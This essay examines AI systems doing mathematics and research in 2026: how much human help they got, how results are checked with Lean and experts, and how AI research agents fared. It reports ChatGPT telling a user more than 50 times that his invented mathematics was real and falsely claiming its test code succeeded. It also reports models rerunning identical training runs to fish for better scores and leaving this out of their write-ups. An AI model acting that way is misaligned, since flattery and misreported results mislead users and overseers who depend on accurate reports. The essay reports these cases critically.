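Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt is scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort. He is right if we measure by length. Much of the prompt could be reworded for a problem in any branch of mathematics, and a good laboratory head could have written the rules about independence and crowded approaches.

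Whoever wrote the list of errors, by contrast, knew how attempts on this conjecture go wrong. One error is counting a closed route that repeats an edge as a cycle. If such routes counted, you could cover any edge twice by walking along it and back, and the conjecture would be trivial. Another is creating a bridge during a reduction. Proofs about graphs often shrink the graph and apply the result to the smaller one, but if the smaller graph has a bridge, it has no double cover and the argument fails. A novice could perhaps have got a similar list by asking a model for common mistakes, but would have had to trust it.

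The prompt also contains a faint hint. It lists eleven kinds of approach, and OpenAI's proof uses one of them, flows. A flow assigns a direction and a value to every edge so that the total entering each point equals the total leaving it. Any graph theorist would have listed flows, and the model's training data surely covered them, but because of the hint, the proof only just qualifies as an autonomous result.

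Telling the model to assume that a proof exists was riskier, because if the conjecture had been false, all 64 agents would have been searching for a proof that didn't exist. Expert opinion isn't a safe guide to whether a conjecture is true. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements like a square grid were essentially the best possible. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks this belief probably held them back, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Price avoided this risk by asking for a proof or a disproof.

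One successful prompt can't show which instructions mattered. The Decoder reports that the model finished in just under an hour, although the prompt told it to work for eight, so it evidently didn't need every instruction. Perhaps the definitions and the first sentence of the task would have been enough. Testing this would require running the prompt many times with and without the graph theory.

OpenAI attributes the proof entirely to the model. Experts again improved the result afterwards. Bloom praised the proof but criticized its missing citations. Oum (2026) rewrote parts of it in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* to make it more accessible.

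### How much help did the models get?

Five months earlier, OpenAI's staff had been far more involved. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published the ten First Proof problems and gave everyone a week to solve them with AI. The rules barred people from giving the models any mathematical help. When the organizers tried language models themselves, they got confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

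OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. They asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The company at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but concluded from the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that it was wrong. That left five answers it considered likely to be correct. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, asked how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved.

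On 20 February OpenAI updated its report with a simple prompting strategy meant to replace the human intervention. But The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the company had tried the strategy on only one of the proofs and had not kept clear transcripts of the original work. OpenAI had therefore hardly shown that it could do without human help.

The organizers removed the doubt in June by running the next round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours and no contact with anybody. Thirty expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that was flawless or needed only minor corrections. For a problem about random processes in physics-like equations,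 one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

This is better evidence than any single success, because the organizers fixed the problems in advance and published every answer. It shows that by June publicly available models could often prove research-level statements without steering. They did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question.

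A second case involving a non-mathematician came in August. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one vertical line, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 agents. It still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum to 67.2 percent by combining the work of several number theorists.

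Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself." Claude made the mathematical choices and decided to switch to a more tractable question. Two of the agents developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed. Most of the others checked the arguments. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist validate the result. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians did so, and two outside specialists examined the paper. An ordinary amateur would not have had access to the unreleased model or to colleagues who could validate the result.

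Humans were apparently least involved in an October result, an algorithm for 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether you can set n true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. In the new algorithm, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows.

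Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens "and no human input." Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Somebody must at least have given the model a task, but the statement doesn't include the wording, so readers can't examine the prompt as they can OpenAI's. Anthropic also published a formal proof in Lean. The paper's page gives the level of human understanding as "some parts," which suggests that the people involved didn't direct the model through the argument, since they didn't yet understand all of it.

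The models needed less and less help between February and October, but the cases come from two companies and very different problems. The largest result of the year, November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't fit the pattern, because Alpöge guided the search. He moved from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Sumner had encouraged an earlier Claude model to attack the same problem, but that attempt failed. The November model may just have been better, but the hardest problems may also still have benefited from an expert's direction.

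### How many attempts failed?

News stories about amateurs' successes don't show how often amateurs fail. Ten successes could come from 100 attempts on open problems or from 10,000, and the stories would read the same. A novice's chance of success would be one in ten in the first case and one in a thousand in the second. Price had tried other Erdős problems before number 1196, but the accounts of his success don't include how many.

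Companies seldom say how many of their attempts failed either. At the end of July OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and put the cost at less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If it had tried a hundred problems at that price, each solution would have cost up to $20,000. Willison also wanted to see the prompts.

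The October release of 372 results is more informative, because OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried. By the company's own classification, the model fully solved about 6 percent of them. That is a large number of theorems, but someone who picked one of those problems at random would have had a poor chance of getting a full solution. First Proof's success rate was much higher, but its contributors had already proved every statement in at most eight pages, so the organizers knew that short proofs existed. On the other hand, the organizers had tested the ten problems on several models beforehand, and those models solved none of them within 30 minutes.

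None of these figures compares novices with experts, so they can't show whether Price would have succeeded more often with ten years of experience in number theory.

### Who had asked the question?

In all these cases an expert had stated the problem before anyone gave it to a model. Price pasted in a conjecture from a website that a mathematician maintains, and didn't need to know what would count as a solution because Erdős and two colleagues had settled that in 1966. Gowers used Nathanson's questions, and OpenAI took a famous conjecture and defined every term. The First Proof organizers also checked in advance that language models could understand their problems. Ana, the amateur with the swift records, had no such help and made a mistake in stating her question.

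Experts contributed in these cases, but the person using the AI didn't have to be one. A good list of problems spares a novice the most difficult part of directing research, which is choosing the question. This works as long as the list has unsolved problems left and the novice is happy to work on other people's questions.

Gowers offers another reason for caution. In combinatorics, mathematicians tend to start from a question and reason backwards from it. In other areas, they often start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads. That requires judging which observations are interesting, and he wasn't sure how good models would be at that. His own problems and the cycle double cover conjecture fit his description of combinatorics well. But the later cases extend beyond combinatorics, since Claude's result on the zeros belongs to analytic number theory and First Proof covered ten fields.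 The successes have a precise question in common more than a branch of mathematics.

Expertise can even be a hindrance. Tao suspected "some kind of mental block" behind the long failure to solve problem 1196, and Sutherland suggests that experts and students spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Models pick up these reputations from their training. OpenAI had to forbid its model to answer that the problem was open, and Anthropic thinks Sumner's encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. Price didn't know that his problem was supposed to be difficult, so its reputation couldn't discourage him. This advantage may be limited to problems that experts have misjudged, though, and a novice can identify those only by trying them.

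Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that choosing what to study is "more a judgement call" and that humans will do it for a while. Sumner's case is a partial exception, because when his question was too hard, Claude found one it could answer. But that question already existed, since number theorists had been raising that percentage for decades. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

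## Who can tell whether an AI's mathematics is right?

Liam Price got his proof without an expert, but he needed other people to tell him it was valid. How much help a person needs to check a result depends more on the form it comes in than on how hard it was to find.

### Four kinds of check

A mathematical result can be far easier to check than to find. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. After someone constructed one of size 428 in 2005, the smallest size without a known example was 668. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a matrix of that size among the results of the language-model era. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill such a grid, so nobody could find the matrix by trying them all. But a computer can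 check a finished grid in about a second by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. A reader can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture just as easily, using fractions.

This works only when there is an object to examine. If someone claimed that no Hadamard matrix of size 668 exists, a checker would have to follow an argument that rules out all 2^446,224 grids at once. The table ranks results by how much effort they take to check, from least to most.

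| What the AI produces | What the checker does | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit example | Calculates | Anyone with a computer and the definition |
| A formal proof | Runs the software and reads the formal statement | Someone who can use the software, plus someone who knows what the statement should be |
| A short written proof | Reads every step | A mathematician who knows the methods, in hours or days |
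| A long proof in a specialised field | Learns the background and reads every step | A few specialists, over months or years |

Even Gowers had to pass his harder sumset result to Rajagopal, and longer proofs are more difficult to check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had spent months reading the draft when a colleague posted it online in November 2026.

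### What a proof assistant takes over

Someone reading an ordinary proof has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this, so the length of the proof hardly matters. The written versions of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages, too many for anyone to read. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Yet the checking took about a day. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled on the day of the announcement. A second checker, written independently by other programmers, accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude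 Code and didn't need to understand the argument to do so.

The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day together with the wider Lean community. Their statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days earlier:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
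- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software answered the last three questions. For the first, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted the wording in Mathlib.

Bugs in proof checkers became a more pressing concern in 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models got very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people began to worry that an agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has never seen one do this unless somebody asked it to. The Lean community now has 36 checkers, on the theory that they won't all share a bug, and Breitner wrote one that has a formal proof of correctness.

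Software has replaced expert readers for checking individual steps, and it checks them better. But somebody first has to write the theorem in Lean, and in much of mathematics nobody can do that yet. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) went through 207 papers that a leading journal had published since 2020 and formalised the main results of 50. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that the other papers use. The team judged that, for 30 of the papers, supplying the definitions would be a major research project in itself.

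### Proving the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone gives it to an AI but leaves out "above 2". The AI can disprove this version by pointing out that 2 is not the sum of two primes. The proof checker Lean will correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture will still be unresolved.

Careful people make this kind of mistake often. Browning and the rest of the Annals team wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one. They then had AI models audit the statements, which turned up mistakes in 11. The models also found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption in another seven papers. One theorem includes a factor of log ℓ, where ℓ measures the size of certain sets, but doesn't require ℓ to be at least 2. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero, and the theorem implies that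 a positive number is at most zero. Any specialist would exclude that case without being told to, but a program wouldn't. Formal Conjectures, a much larger public collection that Google DeepMind started, had merged 511 corrections to its statements by October 2026, according to Browning and colleagues.

The paper about that collection, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), distinguishes between mistakes in translation, unstated conventions, and errors in the original text. Someone who knows Lean but not the subject can usually fix a mistake in translation, but will find an error in the original much harder to fix because the formal version matches the text.

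Erdős problem 124 had such an error. In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle proved it in Lean by itself. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal, Buzzard replied that someone who cared about Erdős problems should first confirm that the statement was correct. Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every whole number is a sum of distinct members of a sequence. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying nobody noticed this until Aristotle solved the weaker version within hours.

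Some famous conjectures can also become too easy to prove when they are restated. Vaught's conjecture concerns the number of different countable structures that can obey a given set of axioms. In its simplest form, it says that this number can't be an infinity larger than that of the whole numbers but smaller than that of the real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, says that no such infinity exists, so the conjecture follows immediately for anyone who assumes it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, rejected this form of the conjecture for that reason. A logician would want a proof of the more careful version.

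Experts can even disagree about what a problem means, and Lean can't settle that kind of disagreement. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can if a suitable outside force acts on the fluid, which the institute's official statement of the problem allows. Scientific American reported that the problem was solved as written, but not in the form many experts imagine, and that some might call the force a loophole. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled that the problem was solved.

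A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof that comes with it is correct. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the written one. The theorem holds, but readers can't rely on Lean to confirm any particular step of the written argument.

### DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Aletheia's verifier, an AI component that reads proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians then narrowed these down to 27 serious candidates. Most of these mathematicians didn't specialise in the relevant areas, so domain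 experts examined the 27. The team could not grade 12 of the 212 answers, for instance because the question was too open-ended. They graded the other 200 as follows.

| Experts' judgement | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but mathematically meaningless | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers. Only 13 of the remaining 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and to find them, somebody had to know what he meant. Often the model had used the wrong meaning of a term because nobody had given it the conventions of Bloom's site. "Convolution", for instance, can refer to two different operations.

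Mathematicians had already published solutions to eight of even these 13 problems. The team at one point believed it had nine new solutions, but the count fell to five as people found older papers. According to Feng and colleagues, the longest and most arduous part of the project was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. The answer to one problem was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Another problem was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

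Problem 75 had several of these faults. The problem is to find an infinite graph that needs uncountably many colours if joined points must have different colours, but in which every finite piece contains a large set of points with no edges between them. Erdős meant a graph with the smallest uncountable number of points, but his 1995 paper omits this condition in one place, and the website copied the omission. Aletheia solved the easier problem that resulted, using a much larger graph. Its solution was essentially in a paper that Erdős had co-written in 1982. Its proof also contained an invalid step, which the team repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis. A formal proof would have caught this step but not the other faults.

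The experts thought that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They concluded that a proof assistant or a non-mathematician may be able to verify a solution, but that only expert mathematicians can accurately judge its significance. Judging the significance of more famous results also takes expertise. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that specialists care mostly about the two-variable case of the Jacobian conjecture, which the counterexample doesn't resolve.

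Formal proofs don't remove the need to search for earlier work either. Problem 728 had a Lean proof from the start, but a forum participant still had to search the literature, and Tao found more earlier work, as *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges. Price's friend Kevin Barreto, who had helped produce the proof, stressed that it closely followed earlier human arguments.

The DeepMind figures are now out of date, and people often misread them. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the 13 include old solutions and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open. More recent tests avoid part of the difficulty by requiring a proof in Lean. In *OEIS Open* (2026), AI agents settled 147 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, about 30 percent, at $50 per conjecture. On a random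 subset with a larger budget, the best models settled 43 to 44 percent. The rate is far lower on problems an expert has picked for interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 for each of 68 such problems that were still open in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent.

These figures are shares of problems solved, whereas the 6.5 percent is the share of answers that were any good. In the newer tests, Lean rejects every invalid proof before anyone sees it, so a person has to check only whether the problem was stated correctly, whether the result is new and whether it matters.

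### Two readers

When the software can't sort the answers and most of them are bad, even a fairly good reader's judgment is hard to trust. At DeepMind's rate of 6.5 percent, 65 of every 1,000 answers would be good and 935 would be bad. If a reader accepted 90 percent of the good answers and 30 percent of the bad ones (both rates are invented), they would accept about 59 good answers and 281 bad ones, so only 17 percent of the accepted answers would be good.

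A stricter reader also accepts 90 percent of the good answers but only 3 percent of the bad ones. This reader accepts 59 good answers, as before, and 28 bad ones, so 68 percent of the accepted answers are good. In general, if g is the base rate, a the chance of accepting a good answer and b the chance of accepting a bad one, the share of accepted answers that are good is ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

When few of the answers are correct, how often a reader accepts wrong ones (b) matters far more than how often they accept correct ones (a). If the lenient reader learned to recognise every correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise only from 17 to 19 percent. Experts are valuable here because they can reject a wrong proof that looks fine to most people, such as a polished one with a single bad step.

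The difference between the readers shrinks as the share of good answers rises. When 60 percent of all answers are good, 82 percent of those the lenient reader accepts are good, compared with 98 percent for the strict reader. The lenient reader might do for someone who is just curious, but a mathematician who wants to build on the results would still prefer the strict one.

### Ten old answers and one new one

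OpenAI had a public embarrassment over checking in October 2025 and a clear success seven months later. That October, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney used GPT-5 to search the literature for solutions to Erdős problems. Sellke announced that it had found answers to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil deleted the post.

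The mistake came from the word "open". On Bloom's site it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, as Sawhney and Sellke explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, complained that GPT-5 had merely scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. This is a little unfair, since finding papers that Bloom had missed was useful and was what the two mathematicians wanted. The error was Weil's, and checking the proofs line by line wouldn't have exposed it, because they were correct. Bloom could correct it at once because he knew what his labels meant.

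In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof before announcing it. Nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, then published a simpler version with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

The conjecture is that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. The disproof is a counterexample, but checking it means following a proof, because nobody could draw the points and count the pairs. In the nine mathematicians' version, the number of pairs is at least about n to the power 1 + ε, where ε is roughly 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That formula guarantees twice as many pairs as points only once n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

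The proof also lies outside the problem's field, discrete geometry. In a square grid, many pairs of points are the same distance apart because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. The model replaced the whole numbers with a sequence of larger and larger number systems from algebraic number theory, in which such coincidences are far more common. Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew this kind of number theory, although he had little experience with the unit distance problem. He soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Gowers has thought about the problem, but he wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail. An expert on a problem may therefore be unable to check its solution, and somebody has to know enough to send the proof to the right person.

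Besides approving the proof, the mathematicians improved it and assessed its significance. Will Sawin simplified it by showing that the construction could use a single prime number where the model had used many. Bloom asked whether the result had taught anyone something new about discrete geometry and gave a "moderated yes": number theory evidently has more to offer the subject than people had suspected, but the proof contains no powerful new geometric tools. A certificate of correctness wouldn't have supplied comments like these, which help other mathematicians decide what to work on next.

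### Three weeks with chronoarithmics

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto who hadn't finished high school, looked for an expert to read his mathematics but couldn't find one. In May 2025 he had asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks, and some 300 hours of conversation, the chatbot convinced him that they had invented a new kind of mathematics, "chronoarithmics", that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprinted New York Times investigation, draws on the full transcript.

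Brooks was sceptical and wanted proof. ChatGPT wrote programs to test the theory and claimed success even though they made little progress. Brooks had no training in programming and couldn't tell that the claim was false. Tao, whom the reporters consulted, noticed that the chatbot was "blurring precise technical math terminology with more informal interpretations", which is a warning sign to a mathematician. He added that a model will often cheat when someone asks it for code to verify something.

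Even someone who knows no mathematics can test a claim to have broken a code, by having a stranger encrypt a message and seeing whether the claimant can read it. But the stranger has to choose the message and check the answer, and for most of those three weeks ChatGPT did both. Brooks wrote to government agencies and researchers, almost none of whom answered. One cryptography expert sent him puzzles to crack but then stopped responding, according to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*.

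Brooks and Price each had an impressive answer from ChatGPT that they couldn't judge on their own. But Price's answer addressed a precise question that mathematicians already wanted to settle, and he could send it to Barreto. Nobody can tell from one case how often people end up like Brooks, especially since those who never discover the mistake don't contact a newspaper.

### Models checking models

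Brooks discovered his mistake by asking a different model, Google's Gemini, but only on his second try. The first time, he described the theory in a leading way, and Gemini replied that his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". A week or so later, he opened a new conversation and asked neutrally how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". When the New York Times reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue his ChatGPT conversation from the middle, both went along with the theory too. A model is evidently a better checker when it starts without the history and the prompt doesn't reveal which answer the user hopes for. All these models date from 2025. In a later test with a simulated delusional user, a newer ChatGPT model and Claude pushed back, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, according to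 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

Models have become better at checking proofs. In December 2025, more than two thirds of the graded answers that Aletheia's verifier had accepted were fundamentally flawed. In February 2026, Aletheia tried the ten problems of the first First Proof challenge, where OpenAI submitted an answer it later judged wrong. Aletheia answered six, and experts judged all six answers publishable after minor revisions, although two of the seven experts who read one of them wanted more detail before calling it correct. On the other four, it either reported finding no solution or ran out of time (InfoQ, 2026). For somebody who can't check proofs, this restraint is more useful than a few extra solutions. But six answers are a small sample, and the First Proof problems were newly written by mathematicians who had already solved them,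 which left less room for misunderstanding than Erdős's old notes did.

Models now also catch errors that experts miss. Mathematicians with experience in Lean had reviewed the Annals project without catching the 11 mistakes. About eight hours after Masullo's 940-page draft went online, his colleague Ravi Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems they found in it with various AI models. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and when it succeeds, the statement has usually been written down wrongly.

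In all three examples the models found faults, and a person can usually check a fault. A reader who learns that a theorem fails when ℓ is 1 can substitute 1 and confirm it. When a model finds no faults, the reader has no specific case to test. To address this, the Annals project audited every statement three times, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and had people review what the models found. As of October, nobody had found another mistake in the 50 statements.

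The models could find the seven missing assumptions because the theorems were false without them. The condition that Erdős left out of problem 75 was easier to miss, because the question still made sense without it and had a correct answer. DeepMind's team learned that this was the wrong question only after consulting outside experts.

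## What do experts find when AI does research outside mathematics?

An analysis in biology can run without an error message and still give the wrong answer. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents' scientific judgement, includes an example from the study of histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. Cells attach chemical marks to histones, and the agent has to find the parts of the genome that carry one particular mark. This mark tends to cover long stretches, but the software's default setting is meant for marks that cover short ones. An agent that keeps the default gets a list of regions that looks complete, but the software has broken the long stretches into fragments and underestimated how much of the genome they cover.

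A proof assistant would find no error here, because the software ran correctly with a setting that didn't suit the mark. A biologist who knew that the mark is broad would wonder why all the regions were so short.

### Why a finished paper proves so little

One mistake can lead to others. Biologists can measure which genes are active in single cells, but stray RNA from elsewhere in the sample sometimes contaminates the measurements. Huang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an AI agent overlooks this contamination, so a gene seems unusually active in one group of cells. The agent accepts the gene as a marker of that group, then concludes that the gene drives what those cells do. It has mishandled the data, run a comparison that the data couldn't support, and overstated the result. The resulting paper could still read well, and a laboratory might plan its next experiments around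 it.

The surest way to catch such mistakes is to redo the experiment or test a prediction that follows from its result, which can take months. Rerunning the code is quick but only repeats the mistake, as Ana found with her swifts.

Other researchers often can't reproduce an AI system's results, even when they have its code. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of a research project, most of them in AI research itself. The developers of 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Without a record of the runs, a reader can't tell whether the published result came from the only attempt or the best of many. The developers of only 38 percent described any method for checking that a result was new, though this figure is rougher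 because the people who classified the systems agreed less often about it.

Some developers have tested AI-written papers by submitting them to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give good reasons not to rely on this test. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

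### Asking the people who had already answered the question

Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed referees, who had already spent months on the question the AI was given. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each question to an agent. The papers weren't public yet, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would grade a conference submission.

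One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, to warn when incoming data no longer resemble the data the model has been given. Neither question included hints about promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented graphics processors and web access. The organizers fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no scientific help.

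The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the one on personas got a 2 and the one on the detector got a 1.

Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and both were impressed by the literature reviews. But the agents gave up on good ideas after weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered for the detector within 14 hours, using data it had altered to imitate a real change. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it had been looking for didn't exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a few signals is weak evidence about the others.

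Each agent could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer, and the detector paper's reviewer had already made Nguyen's point in more technical language, objecting that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". Across fifteen rounds of review, the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

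The AI reviewers were therefore fairly good at finding faults. But they listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. An expert supervisor might have redirected the agents with a sentence or two, such as "forget the wording and test this on real data." Kirgis and colleagues didn't try this, so nobody knows whether it would have saved either paper. Still, this looks more like a failure of direction than of checking, because the agents had enough information to see that their approach was failing but didn't change it.

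The engineering went better than expected. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. One agent also produced a minor finding that interested the reviewers. Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training it only on the *style* of such answers didn't have this effect.

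Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several organizers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards negative results. But when the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the problems recurred. This time the agent found data with a real change in it, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had little money to test its best idea on a larger scale.

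### A method that didn't work, well described

A more measurable goal might have suited the agents better. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, set such a goal in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). A model had to invent a training technique that matched a recent human one it had never seen. The human technique has a language model learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

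On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only what the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

The models' own write-ups gave a better impression of the work. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. This raises the reported score even if the method is useless, because training involves chance. If scores vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention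 its own at all.

Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or that others had already published the main ideas. Owen and Bye concede that the statements weren't directly untrue, so a novice who checked each sentence against the data might have found nothing wrong. To see the problem, a reader had to know the earlier methods or go through the records of the runs. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

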